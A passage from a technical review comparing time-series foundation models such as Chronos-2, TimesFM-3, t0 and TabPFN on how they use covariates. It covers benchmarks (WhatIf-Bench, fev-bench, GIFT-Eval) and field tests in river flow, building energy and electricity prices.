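| TabPFN-3.5 | 50.8% | 32.8% | 21 |
| Chronos-2 | 50.8% | 32.2% | 0.07 |
| TiRex-2 | 46.7% | 26.7% | 0.08 |
| XGBoost | 42.9% | 21.9% | 0.07 |
| Linear regression | 26.2% | 0% | 0.002 |

The two language models ranked highest, even though they saw only numbers and placeholder names, so they could not draw on knowledge of servers or traffic. The scoring also put them at a disadvantage, because they gave a single forecast while the TSFMs gave nine quantiles. The language models' developers have since released newer ones, so these results probably understate what language models could do on this benchmark by December 2026. However, the two tested models take thousands of times longer per forecast than most of the TSFMs, and t0-gamma beat both of them on the water networks.

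Ashok and colleagues deliberately kept the regression models simple. When they gave XGBoost recent target values and a few other inputs, its skill rose to 51.6%, just above Chronos-2 and TabPFN-3.5. They chose the best version using the test results, which overstates its skill. Even so, a covariate-aware TSFM is not necessarily better than a fitted model that takes an afternoon to set up.

### Why skill falls on Novel futures

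The models' skill ranged from 48% to 85% on Replay futures and from −7% to 50% on Novel futures. Claude Opus 4.8 fell from 85% to 50%, TimesFM-3 from about 75% to 42%, and TS-ICL from 80% to 24%. XGBoost, which can't extrapolate, fell from 65% to 7%, as expected.

Some of the Novel tasks are close to impossible. In the traffic simulator, an event that multiplies a car's acceleration setting by f adds 6(e^(1.1(f−1)) − 1) seconds to the average delay. If the only past event doubled the setting, it added 12 seconds. The Novel event would use a factor between 7 and 14, which adds between 4,400 and 9.7 million seconds. A model cannot infer this curve from one past event, and no real road has delays of 9.7 million seconds. Every model will score near zero on tasks like this, so they lower the Novel scores but reveal little about how well models would handle a realistic new scenario. Six of the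 29 traffic targets follow similarly steep curves.

The size of the drop also depends on the baseline, because linear regression itself does much worse on Novel futures. When Ashok and colleagues measured skill relative to linear regression, TimesFM-3, Timestral, Chronos-2 and TiRex-2 scored about as high on Novel futures as on Replay futures, or higher. The language models and TS-ICL still scored lower on Novel futures. The first comparison shows that all the models miss much of the response to new covariate values, and the second shows that most TSFMs keep their advantage over linear regression.

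Adding covariates made little difference on Replay futures but a large one on Novel futures. Claude Opus 4.8's Novel skill fell from 75% with one covariate to 19% with five. With five, t0-gamma was the best model at 27%, and TS-ICL fell to −12%. A Novel event moves all five covariates outside their earlier range together, so errors in estimating each effect can add up. Past events also moved the covariates together, so the history gives less evidence about each one separately.

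On Novel futures, models generally scored higher when there were more past events. Claude Opus 4.8's skill rose from 24% on tasks with one past event to 58% on tasks with 64, and Chronos-2's rose from 6% to 35%. Part of this increase comes from other differences between the tasks, such as the length of the history. When only the number of events changed, Claude Opus 4.8 gained 12 points and TimesFM-3 gained 5, while TiRex-2 lost 7. On Replay futures, one past event was usually enough.

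Ashok and colleagues used formulas to add the covariate effects to the benchmark's series after simulating them. They had first tried changing settings inside the simulators, but some runs failed and others moved the system into a state that no model could have forecast from its history. The results measure how well a model infers a formula from examples, and may not carry over to a real data centre. Every covariate in the benchmark also has an effect, so a model never has to recognize a useless one.

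### Payday promotions and the wrong answer to a what-if question

In all the experiments so far, the covariate doesn't coincide with anything else that affects the target. Real covariates often do, as when a manager always times promotions for paydays. If a promotion adds 30 sales and a payday adds 20, a promotion appears to add 50 in the historical data, which is too high for a week without a payday.

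*Forecasting Associations, Not Interventions* (Bai, 2026) measured this error in four models. In the simulated data, an outside cause Z affects both the covariate X and the target Y, and raising X by one unit raises Y by one unit at the same step. Each model forecasts Y twice, once with a higher future path for X and once with a lower one, and the difference between the forecasts is its estimate of the effect. Bai repeats this with a history in which X varies at random, as when a manager picks promotion days by lottery. A model that estimates the true effect should give the same estimate for both histories.

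With Z hidden, Chronos-2's estimate was on average 0.77 higher when the history was not randomized, and TiRex-2's was 0.62 higher. Some gap is unavoidable in this case, since even a regression cannot correct for a cause missing from its data. But when Bai supplied Z for both the history and the forecast period, regression removed the gap completely, while Chronos-2 still had a gap of 0.40 and TiRex-2 had one of 0.77. Most of the gap also remained for TabPFN-TS and for TimesFM-2.5 with residual regression.

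The internal vectors of Chronos-2 and TiRex-2 contained the missing information. Linear formulas applied to these vectors explained 70% to 90% of the variation in the true effect. Similarly, Yang and colleagues found that TSFMs represent trends and cycles in more detail than their forecasts reflect.

Further training on 3,000 synthetic series reduced the gap by up to 83%, but at first it made ordinary forecasts 47% worse. Mixing in series like those from the original pretraining reduced this decline to 10%. Also limiting training to a small set of added weights reduced it to between 1% and 3%, and still narrowed the gap by 52% to 61%. These results make the bottleneck that Ghoroghchian and colleagues proposed less convincing, because much of the apparent conflict between skills can come from the choice of training data.

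Bai also tested pretrained models on two physical systems with randomly set controls, so the true effects of the controls could be measured. The models underestimated these effects by a factor of two to five. These errors count against the suggestion by Ansari and colleagues that Chronos-2 can serve as a simulator for business planning.

### Comparing the three test designs

Chronos-2 is the only model that appears in SimpleTimeBench, the tests by Berthelier and colleagues, and WhatIf-Bench. The conditions it faced were very different.

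| | SimpleTimeBench | Berthelier and colleagues | WhatIf-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|
| Covariate over the forecast period | Unknown | Known | Known |
| When the covariate acts | 48 steps later | Same step | Same step |
| Steps of history | 208 | 12 to 2,304 | 1,024 to about 8,000 |
| Steps to forecast | 48 | 24 to 672 | 128 to 864 |
| Result for Chronos-2 | Random-walk error 4% lower with the copy | Identity error 30% to 96% lower with a week or more of history | 51% less error than repeating the last value |

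Differences in timing explain most of the disagreement. Chronos-2 usually uses a covariate well when its value for each day is known in advance and affects the target that same day. It does much worse when it has to infer from the history that a covariate leads the target. The aggregate test is an exception to the first pattern, and the simulation by Podest and colleagues to the second.

The rankings also depend on what each test permits. SimpleTimeBench's leading-covariate test could not have included TabPFN-TS, because that model does not accept past-only covariates. Berthelier and colleagues found that TabPFN-TS outperformed Chronos-2, but TabPFN-3.5, a newer version used in the same way, only tied with Chronos-2 on WhatIf-Bench. WhatIf-Bench's horizons of 128 steps or more probably explain part of this difference, since TabPFN-TS did best at short horizons. Although TabPFN-3.5 and Chronos-2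 tied overall, TabPFN-3.5 led by 15 points on data centres and trailed by 6 on water networks.

SimpleTimeBench's published results do not cover t0, TimesFM-3, TiRex-2 or Timestral. A more useful version of the test would give each of these models the same covariate with leads from 0 to 48 steps and with short and long histories, which could show where each model stops detecting the lead.

Even a complete set of such tests would not show how much these abilities matter in practice. Most of the constructed relationships contain no noise, which makes small differences in error look large. In the identity test on electricity use with the longest history, TabPFN-TS's error was 0.0056, a third lower than Chronos-2's 0.0085. If the target also had unpredictable noise with a variance of 0.1 on the same scale, the errors would be about 0.106 and 0.109, a difference of 3%. The gap in the aggregate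 test would remain large even with that noise.

*Foundation or Formula?* notes that simulation prevents leakage of particular series, but a model may still have trained on similar series from the same process. Berthelier and colleagues drew half of their synthetic data from KernelSynth, which Amazon used to train Chronos-2. TabPFN-TS still did better than Chronos-2 at short horizons, so training on similar data did not guarantee success there. A grocer or a grid operator cannot learn from a constructed test how often their own covariates lead the target, how noisy they are, or how many are useless.

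## Covariates switched on and off in public benchmarks

Constructed tests measure whether a model can use a covariate, but not how much covariates improve forecasts of real series. The cleanest way to measure that improvement is to run one trained model on the same benchmark tasks with and without covariates, so that any difference in error comes from the covariates.

### What fev-bench and GIFT-Eval contain

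fev-bench suits this comparison because 68 of its 100 tasks have time-varying covariates or several targets. The breakdown below follows the task lists published by Shchur and colleagues.

| Kind of task | Number | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| One target, no time-varying covariates | 32 | Road traffic, hospital admissions |
| Several targets, no covariates | 26 | Cloud monitoring, transformer readings |
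| Known-future covariates | 30 | Electricity prices, retail sales |
| Past-only covariates | 12 | Wind power, UK COVID cases |

Twelve of the 30 tasks with known-future covariates also have past-only ones. Energy and retail supply 33 of the 42 tasks in the last two rows. Shchur and colleagues count 46 tasks with covariates because they include four whose only covariates are fixed attributes of each series. Neither Chronos-2 nor t0 accepts such attributes.

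GIFT-Eval has 97 tasks, built from 55 datasets at up to three forecast horizons, counting each sampling frequency as a separate dataset. Shchur and colleagues count 43 tasks with several targets and none with covariates, although Meyer and colleagues report that a few of the series do come with covariates. Only four of the datasets are from retail, compared with 20 of the 96 in fev-bench. GIFT-Eval can therefore test whether related targets help predict each other, but it provides almost no evidence about covariates such as promotions, holidays or weather forecasts.

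### The size of the gains

The table shows skill scores for quantile forecasts on fev-bench. The last column converts each gain into a reduction in loss.

| Model and tasks | Without | With | Reduction in loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chronos-2, 42 tasks with covariates | 40.9% | 47.0% | 10% |
| TabPFN-TS, same 42 tasks | 34.1% | 42.5% | 13% |
| t0-alpha, 30 tasks with known-future covariates | 36.7% | 43.0% | 10% |
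| t0-alpha, 12 tasks with past-only covariates | 32.9% | 35.6% | 4% |
| Chronos-2, 35 tasks with several targets | 54.4% | 55.0% | 1% |
| Toto 1.0, same 35 tasks | 54.1% | 54.7% | 1% |

Skill is measured relative to the seasonal naive forecast, so a gain in skill must be converted to show how much covariates reduced the model's own loss. Without covariates, t0-alpha's skill score of 36.7% means that its loss was 0.633 times the seasonal naive loss. With known-future covariates, it was 0.570 times that loss. Dividing 0.570 by 0.633 gives 0.90, so the gain of 6.3 points is a 10% reduction in loss.

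For t0-alpha, Meyer and colleagues give a 95% interval of 2.2 to 10.9 points for the gain from known-future covariates and 1.0 to 4.2 points for the gain from past-only ones. They resampled tasks to get these intervals, which treats the tasks as independent. But the 30 tasks with known-future covariates come from 19 datasets, some of which appear at two or three time scales, so the true uncertainty is probably larger.

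TabPFN-TS gained more from covariates than Chronos-2 did, even though it received no past-only covariates and so could not improve in 12 of the 42 tasks. Chronos-2 still had the better final score. The larger gain doesn't necessarily mean that TabPFN-TS uses covariates better, because its forecasts without them were much worse and left more error to remove. A gain from covariates is therefore hard to interpret without the model's score without them.

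Extra targets helped very little, possibly because a long history of one series already reflects the others. Enough past values of one variable can generally reconstruct the full state of a noiseless deterministic system (Takens's theorem). Real series are noisy, so the theorem is only a partial explanation. The mix of tasks also matters, since 15 of the 35 come from Datadog.

Ansari and colleagues found that group attention raised Chronos-2's skill score by 4.1 points and its win rate by 10.7 points over all 100 tasks. The skill score gain corresponds to a 6% or 7% reduction in loss. The win rate rose more because strong models have similar losses, so a small improvement lets a model outperform many others.

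That figure combines the effect of covariates with the effect of sharing information among the separate series in a batch. Chronos-2 used this sharing in these runs, and it improved forecasts even on tasks with one target and no covariates. The 6.1-point gain on the 42 covariate tasks would add about 2.5 points to the score for the whole benchmark. If the 4.1 points refer to the same loss, covariates account for about three fifths of the total.

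Switching off a part the network learned to rely on could also make the forecast without covariates artificially bad. This seems to be a minor problem for Chronos-2, because the version that Ansari and colleagues trained without attention across series lost three to four points, about as much as the full model did with group attention switched off.

The starting point matters more for t0-alpha. Across its two groups of tasks combined, its skill score is about 35.6% without covariates and 41.0% with them. TiRex, which uses only the target's history, scores 38.7% on the same 42 tasks, so more than half of t0-alpha's gain only brings it level with a good univariate model.

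Jain and Sen ran Google's TimesFM-3 in univariate and multivariate modes on fev-bench, GIFT-Eval and the newer TIME benchmark. In univariate mode it matched or beat the other pretrained models they tested, and in multivariate mode it had the best average rank on all three benchmarks. They report the comparison as average ranks, which cannot be converted into a reduction in loss. The closest equivalent for CITRAS-FM is a comparison with a version retrained without shifted attention, which could not use known-future covariates. The full model led that version by 2.6 points on the 42 tasks, a reduction in loss of about 4%.

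### A few tasks produce much of the gain

Covariates reduced t0-alpha's loss by 10% on average, but the effect varied widely between tasks. The loss fell by 51% on German electricity prices, where the covariates are the grid operator's day-ahead forecasts of demand and of solar and wind output, and by 43% on daily Rossmann sales. Known-future covariates made the forecast worse on 11 tasks. The largest increase in loss was 15%, on an electricity series recorded every 15 minutes, with weather as the covariate.

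Skill scores average the logarithms of the loss ratios, so each task's contribution to the gain can be calculated. The total for the 30 tasks is 30 × ln(0.570/0.633), or −3.14. German prices contribute ln(0.49), or −0.71, and daily Rossmann sales ln(0.57), or −0.56. These two tasks produce about 40% of the total gain. On the other 28, covariates reduced the loss by an average of about 6.5%.

Among the energy and retail tasks used to test Chronos-2, covariates also helped most on German electricity prices and Rossmann sales. Both datasets have covariates with a strong, immediate effect that changes from day to day, such as wind, which lowers electricity prices, and store closures, which reduce sales to zero.

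The benchmark's mix of fields also affects the rankings. When Shchur and colleagues gave each of the seven fields equal weight, which reduced the influence of energy and retail, Chronos-2's lead over TiRex shrank from 4.7 points to 3.6. TabPFN-TS, which uses known-future covariates, fell from just above Toto 1.0 to just below it. The gain from using covariates may be much larger than the benchmark average for a retailer with a good promotion calendar, and zero for a hospital with no useful covariates.

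Meyer and colleagues also checked what t0-alpha was using in the German price data by shifting the two covariate columns forwards or backwards in time. The loss rose smoothly with the size of the shift and roughly doubled at 16 hours, to about the level without covariates. They then shuffled the hours within each column. This destroyed the connection with the price, yet the forecast was still somewhat better than without the columns. They attribute this to information the shuffled values still carry about the general level.

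The test confirms that t0-alpha matches the covariates to the price hour by hour. If the covariate columns run 16 hours early, the input still contains every value for the coming day, so a model that worked out the offset from the history would forecast almost as accurately. The smooth rise in loss suggests that t0-alpha cannot do this well, much as Chronos-2 failed to find a 48-step lead in constructed data.

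Covariates can also make forecasts worse, so users should compare forecasts with and without them on their own past data. Ansari and colleagues give the same advice about sharing information across series in Chronos-2, a feature they leave off by default.

### The "minimal benefit" on GIFT-Eval

Ghoroghchian and colleagues, who built SimpleTimeBench, ran a similar comparison on GIFT-Eval datasets and reached a more negative conclusion. The win rate in this table is the share of tasks on which the multivariate mode had the lower error.

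| Model | MASE, univariate | MASE, multivariate | Win rate, MASE | CRPS, univariate | CRPS, multivariate | Win rate, CRPS |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chronos-2 | 0.81 | 0.77 | 62.5% | 0.62 | 0.59 | 56.3% |
| Moirai | 0.93 | 0.93 | 59.1% | 0.74 | 0.75 | 50.0% |
| Toto | 0.73 | 0.72 | 100% | 0.66 | 0.65 | 87.5% |

They conclude that multivariate models "often derive minimal benefit from covariates", noting that the win rates of Chronos-2 and Moirai are barely better than chance. Covariates improved Toto's MASE on every task, but only by 1.2% on average.

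This reading fits Moirai and Toto better than Chronos-2, whose MASE fell by about 5%, more than t0-alpha gained from past-only covariates on fev-bench. The win rates also seem to rest on too few tasks to establish a benefit or rule one out. Chronos-2's two percentages would correspond to 10 and 9 wins out of 16, and a model with even odds on each task would win at least 10 of 16 about 23% of the time.

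The larger problem is that GIFT-Eval consists mainly of single series and groups of related targets, although Ghoroghchian and colleagues describe the extra inputs as past covariates. A small gain there is consistent with the 1% reduction that Chronos-2 and Toto 1.0 achieved on fev-bench tasks with several targets. It provides little evidence about known-future covariates, which produced the largest gains on fev-bench.

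Ghoroghchian and colleagues suggest that either GIFT-Eval lacks tasks where covariates matter or the models cannot extract the information from them. For Chronos-2, the fev-bench results support the first explanation, since its loss fell by 10% on tasks with real covariates. The second may still be right for past-only leading indicators, which Chronos-2 used poorly in the river and share-price tests.

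### Why univariate models still rank high

TiRex and TimesFM-2.5 do not use covariates, yet they score within about seven points of the best model on fev-bench. The table gives skill scores from Meyer and colleagues for all 100 tasks and for the 42 with covariates. The last column, calculated from the other two, gives scores for the remaining 58 tasks.

| Model | All 100 tasks | 42 with covariates | Other 58 |
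|---|---|---|---|
| TimesFM-3 | 48.7% | 48.2% | 49.1% |
| Chronos-2 | 47.3% | 47.0% | 47.5% |
| t0-beta | 46.7% | 46.2% | 47.1% |
| TiRex-2 | 45.5% | 44.8% | 46.0% |
| Toto 2.0 (1 billion parameters) | 44.4% | 38.9% | 48.1% |
| TabPFN-TS-3 | 43.1% | 43.3% | 43.0% |
| TiRex | 42.6% | 38.7% | 45.3% |
| TimesFM-2.5 | 42.2% | 37.4% | 45.5% |
| t0-alpha | 42.2% | 39.7% | 44.0% |
| CITRAS-FM | 41.2% | 39.0% | 42.7% |

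One reason is that 58 of the 100 tasks have no time-varying covariates. If TiRex could reduce its loss by 10% on the other 42, its overall loss would fall by only 4.3%, and its score would rise from 42.6% to about 45.1%. That would still move it from eleventh to fifth among the models that Meyer and colleagues list, because the scores are so close together.

Models also differ a lot in how accurately they forecast from the target's own history, and this accuracy affects their scores on every task. On the 58 tasks without covariates, TiRex and TimesFM-2.5 both beat t0-alpha, CITRAS-FM and TabPFN-TS-3. Toto 2.0 beats Chronos-2 on these tasks, although 15 of them use Datadog's own monitoring data, the kind of data Toto was built for.

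The results differ on the 42 tasks with covariates, where the nine highest skill scores all belong to models that accept covariates. But TiRex does much better by win rate than by skill score. It beats its rivals in 68.4% of pairings, compared with 67.4% for TabPFN-TS-3 and 62.8% for t0-alpha, which both have higher skill scores. This is probably because the models with covariates win by large margins on a few tasks, such as German prices, and lose narrowly on many others.

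The remaining explanation is that models use covariates poorly. The evidence for this is that covariates made t0-alpha worse on 11 tasks and that t0-alpha is sensitive to shifted columns. But the benchmark scores cannot show how much usable information the models miss, because the lowest achievable loss on each task is unknown. Fitting a regression or tree model to each dataset with and without the covariates would give a rough estimate.

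A model that ignores covariates can rank high even though covariates reduce the loss by a tenth where they are available. The evidence so far suggests that this is mostly due to the composition of the benchmark and differences in univariate accuracy. Poor use of covariates, especially past-only ones, probably contributes too, but the public scores don't show by how much.

### Leading scores in late 2026

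In the comparison that Meyer and colleagues published in September 2026, TimesFM-3 led fev-bench with 48.7%, ahead of Chronos-2 with 47.3% and t0-beta, the larger successor to t0-alpha, with 46.7%. TimesFM-3's 1.4-point lead over Chronos-2 corresponds to a loss about 2.7% lower. The ranking covers only released zero-shot models and leaves out ensembles, fine-tuned models and systems that choose among several forecasters.

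*TabPFN-3.5* (2026), a report on a newer version of TabPFN, ranks 29 methods, including two variants of Chronos-2. TabPFN-3.5 came sixth, 1.1 points above TabPFN-TS-3, even though TabPFN-3.5 is a general model for tables with no extra training on time series and TabPFN-TS-3 is a specialized version.

TimesFM-3 also led GIFT-Eval in September, with a CRPS of 0.456 relative to seasonal naive. Granite-PatchTST-FM followed with 0.467 and t0-beta with 0.474. Chronos-2 scored 0.485 and the univariate TiRex 0.489, a difference of less than 1%, but on fev-bench Chronos-2's loss was about 8% lower than TiRex's. In October, the largest version of Timestral took over first place on both benchmarks.

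Developers usually run these tests on their own models, and their choices can affect the result. For example, TiRex-2's scores on fev-bench and GIFT-Eval come from different versions of the network, trained on different data.

Developers also self-report whether their training data overlapped with the benchmark. On fev-bench, Shchur and colleagues replace a model's score on any overlapping task with the score of Chronos-Bolt, an older univariate model. This gives developers a reason to avoid training on the test data, but it can understate what a model gains from covariates. t0-alpha's developers declared eight overlapping tasks, and replacing those scores lowered the model's overall score from 42.9% to 42.2%. For Moirai 2.0, the rule replaced 28 of the 100 scores.

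Shchur and colleagues checked whether the replacements affected their comparison by removing the ten tasks on which at least one model had reported overlap, leaving Moirai 2.0 out. The order of the remaining models did not change. The check covers only reported overlap and predates several of the models now at the top.

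## Results in energy, hydrology, retail and other fields

Benchmark averages mix tasks where covariates matter a lot with tasks where they hardly matter. Field studies concentrate on problems with a strong outside driver, such as rain, temperature or wind, and the better studies include a model that specialists already use.

### River flow in Germany

Ansari and colleagues tested Chronos-2 on daily river flow from 1,582 German catchments, which are areas of land that each drain to one point on a river. The covariates were rainfall, solar radiation and temperature. The history ran from 1970 to 1999, and the task was to predict daily flow for 2000, given that year's weather.

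Hydrologists score such predictions with the Nash–Sutcliffe efficiency (NSE):

NSE = 1 − Σ(actual − predicted)² ÷ Σ(actual − mean actual)²

The NSE is 1 for a perfect prediction and 0 for predicting the year's average flow every day. One minus the NSE is the mean squared error divided by the flow's variance.

| Model | Median NSE | Squared error as a share of variance |
|---|---|---|
| Chronos-2, flow history only | 0.15 | 85% |
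| Chronos-2 with weather | 0.68 | 32% |
| Specialised LSTM ensemble | 0.90 | 10% |

The weather made a large difference, but the specialised model still performed much better. It combines several LSTMs (long short-term memory networks, a type of recurrent network) trained on data from all the catchments, with the NSE as the training objective. It also uses fixed attributes such as soil texture and elevation, which Chronos-2 cannot accept. When a river has rare, high peaks, Chronos-2's median forecast tends to be too low for a squared-error score.

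Ansari and colleagues then fine-tuned Chronos-2 (continued its training) on the 1970–1999 data. After 10,000 steps it matched the LSTM ensemble, still as a single model without the fixed attributes. The architecture can therefore represent how rain becomes river flow, but the pretrained model does not infer enough of this from one catchment's history. Part of the reason may be that snow and groundwater can delay the flow by weeks or months, while Chronos-2 works best with delays of up to about 30 steps.

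Overlap with the pretraining data is unlikely to explain the zero-shot score, because the published list of real datasets used to pretrain Chronos-2 includes weather records but no river flows.

This task is a simulation rather than a forecast, because the model uses daily weather for the whole of 2000, which would not have been available in December 1999. It tests how well a model converts known weather into flow, which is useful for studying past floods or climate scenarios. Chronos-2 gained much less in the Delaware River test, where the covariate was known only up to the start of the forecast.

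### Carbon and heat exchange

FLUXNET is a network of instrument towers that measure the exchange of carbon dioxide, water vapour and heat between land and air. Ansari and colleagues used data from 65 sites to predict three daily quantities from June to August 2020: the net exchange of carbon dioxide, the heat carried upwards by evaporation, and the heat carried upwards by warm air. The covariates were air temperature, incoming sunlight and the dryness of the air.

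Zero-shot Chronos-2 with covariates had lower errors for all three quantities than XGBoost, which is standard in this field, whether XGBoost was trained on each site separately or on all sites together. It also did clearly better than Chronos-2 without covariates.

Here the pretrained model beat the specialised one, but the baseline was weaker than in hydrology. Researchers mostly use tree models on these data to fill gaps in past records, and the comparison included no equivalent of the LSTM ensemble.

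### Measured weather and weather forecasts

In both of these tests, Chronos-2 received the weather that actually occurred, so they overstate the accuracy that covariates would give a real forecaster.

The earlier electricity demand example shows how much this can matter. Demand rises by 10 megawatts per degree, and temperatures have a standard deviation of 4 degrees around their seasonal average. If other influences on demand have a standard deviation of 20 megawatts, the root mean squared error without weather data is √(40² + 20²), or 44.7 megawatts. Knowing the true temperature lowers it by 55%, to 20 megawatts. The table shows the reduction when the model receives a weather forecast equal to the true temperature plus an independent error.

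| Standard deviation of the weather error | Model allows for the error | Model treats the forecast as a measurement |
|---|---|---|
| 0 degrees | 55% | 55% |
| 1 degree | 50% | 50% |
| 2 degrees | 40% | 37% |
| 4 degrees | 23% | 0% |

The last column shows results for a model that learned the effect of temperature from measurements. When the weather error is 4 degrees, the covariate does not improve the model's forecasts.

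The problem is therefore larger at longer horizons. Next-day temperature forecasts are usually good, so using measured temperatures instead makes little difference to a test of next-day electricity demand. The carbon-exchange test covers three months and the river test a full year, and for most of those periods a real weather forecast would add almost nothing to the seasonal average.

Running one model twice on the same days, once with measured weather and once with archived weather forecasts, would directly measure the effect of forecast errors, but none of the field studies discussed here did this. The closest evidence is t0-alpha's 51% reduction in loss on German electricity prices, where the covariates were forecasts and so contained errors.

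That result may not carry over to demand or river flow. Traders in the day-ahead market base their bids on similar forecasts, so an error in the wind forecast can move the price just as a real change in wind would, whereas river flow responds only to the rain that actually falls.

### Electricity demand

*Covariates Are the Key to Accurate Probabilistic Building Energy Forecasting* (Kreusel, Hertel and colleagues) reports an independent test on an office building at the Karlsruhe Institute of Technology. One target was the building's hourly electrical load, with a covariate that combined the daily cycle with public holidays. The other was the power used by an air conditioner in its server room, with measured outdoor temperature as the covariate. Each forecast covered three days. The data were unpublished at the time, so no model could have trained on them.

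These are the CRPS values for zero-shot forecasts from four weeks of history. SARIMAX, a seasonal version of ARIMA with regressors, was fitted to the building's data.

| Model | Load without covariate (kW) | Load with covariate (kW) | Cooling without covariate (W) | Cooling with covariate (W) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chronos-2 | 0.93 | 0.86 | 145 | 75 |
| Chronos-Bolt with a separate regression | 0.93 | 0.84 | 138 | 78 |
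| Moirai | 1.08 | 1.12 | 141 | 137 |
| SARIMAX | – | 1.35 | – | 148 |

Adding temperature as a covariate cut Chronos-2's error on cooling by 48%, while adding a holiday covariate cut its error on load by only 8%. Holidays are rare, so even forecasting them perfectly would reduce the average error very little.

SARIMAX's point forecasts for cooling were better than its CRPS suggests, because its poor uncertainty ranges worsened that score. Its mean absolute error was 127 watts, compared with 174 to 185 watts for the pretrained models without the temperature and 95 watts for Chronos-2 with it. But SARIMAX had fixed settings and only four weeks of history, so this test does not show that Chronos-2 would beat a carefully tuned building model.

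Chronos-2's small lead over Chronos-Bolt on cooling may come from the scoring. Kreusel and colleagues averaged the loss over 19 quantiles for Chronos-2 and nine for the other models. The extra quantiles include more extreme ones, which have lower losses. For a well-calibrated, bell-shaped forecast, using 19 quantiles instead of nine lowers the score by about 4%, slightly more than the difference between the two models.

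On one public holiday, Chronos-2 forecast far too much load when given one week of history. It received the holiday flag, but that week contained no earlier holiday from which to learn the effect in context. With 16 weeks of history, which included the previous comparable day about 15 weeks earlier, it lowered its forecast for the holiday. Chronos-Bolt did so with only one week of history because its separate regression had learned the effect of holidays from a year of training data.

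Moirai did not respond properly even with 16 weeks. Kreusel and colleagues trace this to its pretraining. The LOTSA archive contains only past covariates, and the published training code does not support future ones. The network can receive a holiday calendar for the days ahead, but it apparently never learned to use one. This supports the view that Moirai's developers saw "minimal benefit" from covariates because of poor training as well as uninformative data.

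Fine-tuning helped all three TSFMs on building load when they had one week of history, but made Chronos-2 worse when it had four. In cooling forecasts that used temperature, it worsened Chronos-2's CRPS from 85 to 110 watts. The training data came from February and March and the test data from May, so the fine-tuned model had probably learned relationships that no longer held.

Meyer and colleagues forecast hourly electricity demand one day ahead for the whole Australian state of Victoria, with measured temperature and public holidays as covariates. They took the test, which uses data from late 2014, from the user guide of the forecasting library skforecast. Because those data appear twice in t0-alpha's training collection, the team repeated the test on data from late 2024, after every real series in that collection ends.

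On the 2014 data, t0-alpha's error was 10% lower than that of the small Chronos-2 model. On the 2024 data, with a similar history length of about three weeks, it was 3% higher. The later period was harder for every method, including the seasonal naive forecast, but t0-alpha's error rose more than that of any other model tested on both periods. This would be expected if t0-alpha had partly memorized the 2014 series.

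With eleven months of history, the full Chronos-2 had the lowest error in 2024, at 324 megawatts, followed by t0-beta at 335. The two univariate models, Moirai 2.0 and TimesFM-2.5, had errors of 433 and 454. This gap suggests that temperature and holidays helped, but the models differ in other ways, and the test did not run any model both with and without covariates. It also did not include a model fitted to Victorian demand, so it cannot show whether a specialised forecaster would be more accurate.

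### Electricity prices

Day-ahead electricity prices give a fairer test of known-future covariates. One auction sets the prices for all 24 hours of the next day. Bidders already have forecasts of demand and renewable output, and a researcher can give a model exactly the same information.

*Foundation models for electricity price forecasting and battery arbitrage* (Lipiecki and Weron, 2026) compares foundation models with two specialised models on electricity prices in Germany, Poland and Spain from 2021 to 2025. The covariates were demand and renewable forecasts and the latest prices of carbon allowances, gas, oil and coal. The specialised models were LEAR, a regression that shrinks unhelpful coefficients to zero, and a small neural network that outputs a full probability distribution for each hour. Both were refitted regularly on recent data.

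Of the nine pretrained models, only the three from the TabPFN family beat both specialised models in all three markets and on every measure of accuracy. Chronos-2 was competitive but did not consistently beat the specialised models. The TabPFN result is more convincing because Weron helped develop both specialised models and because TabPFN's synthetic training tables cannot have contained these prices.

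The input layout may have favoured TabPFN. Two of its three versions received the same table as the specialised models, with hand-picked earlier prices and a column for the day of the week. Their success therefore reflects both pretraining and the inputs chosen for the specialised models. Chronos-2 received one time step per day, with each hour as a separate series. Its group had 76 series (24 prices, 24 demand forecasts, 24 renewable forecasts and four fuel and carbon prices), more than twice as many as the largest group in its training data.

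In *Evaluating Time Series Foundation Models for Electricity Price Forecasting*, Pan and Ezzat (2026) used the more usual layout of one hourly series. They tested four TSFMs on US prices from 2025, with demand, solar output and fuel prices as covariates. For most of these models, the known pretraining data predates the test prices. The table shows the average quantile loss.

| Model | Without covariates | With covariates | Reduction |
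|---|---|---|---|
| Chronos-2 | 1.866 | 1.631 | 13% |
| TabPFN-TS | 2.083 | 1.787 | 14% |
| TimesFM-2.5 | 1.968 | 1.947 | 1% |
| Toto 1.0 | 1.976 | 1.955 | 1% |
| CING-LEAR (specialised) | – | 1.664 | – |
| Average of Chronos-2 and CING-LEAR | – | 1.541 | – |

Chronos-2 narrowly beat CING-LEAR, an extension of LEAR from Ezzat's own group, but only with covariates. Without them, its loss was 12% higher than CING-LEAR's. Averaging the two forecasts reduced the loss by another 6%, so their errors partly offset each other. A company that already runs a specialised price model may do better to add a TSFM than to switch to one.

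On older data from a 2014 forecasting competition, none of the four TSFMs reached the top five. Toto 1.0 ranked highest of the four, in eighth place, but did poorly on the 2025 prices. Pan and Ezzat see this as a reason to be careful about contamination, since a model's training data could include a public dataset from 2014. But TiDE, a network they trained for the task, also fell from second place on the 2014 data to well below the TSFMs on the 2025 prices, so rankings can change this much between two markets without any contamination.

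Earlier studies reviewed by Lipiecki and Weron were less favourable to TSFMs. Hornek and colleagues tested six models on five European markets without covariates, and none significantly beat a simple seasonal decomposition. Marchesi and colleagues found that zero-shot Moirai was generally less accurate than the specialised neural network, and that covariates added little. The small benefit from covariates is consistent with what Kreusel and colleagues found in Moirai's training code.

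### Price spikes and trading profits

Pan and Ezzat also scored forecasts separately for price spikes, which they defined as the lowest 5% and highest 5% of prices in the test year. Chronos-2 with covariates and CING-LEAR performed well in these hours, and the average of their forecasts was the most accurate in both spike and ordinary hours. Some of the trained neural networks lost less accuracy during spikes, but only because their errors were already large at other times.

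By this definition a tenth of all hours are spikes, so the test is a weak measure of how well models forecast the most extreme prices. Macrocosm, a company that models the US power grid, ran an evaluation on the Texas market that includes such prices, and Meyer and colleagues present it in their report on t0. The models forecast real-time prices in four zones from January 2024 to May 2026. At nine in the morning, each model forecast the next day's prices using 21 covariates available at that time, including demand, renewable output, power-plant outages and weather.

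The evaluation also measured profits from trading on the gap between day-ahead and real-time prices. The Sharpe ratio compares the average daily profit with its variability.

| Model | Mean absolute error ($/MWh) | Profit ($ million) | Sharpe ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| TimesFM-3 | 13.78 | 16.42 | 1.47 |
| Chronos-2 | 13.90 | 14.62 | 1.25 |
| t0-beta | 14.46 | 14.94 | 1.29 |
| t0-alpha | 14.55 | 15.00 | 1.34 |
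| TiRex-2 | 15.22 | 11.21 | 0.97 |
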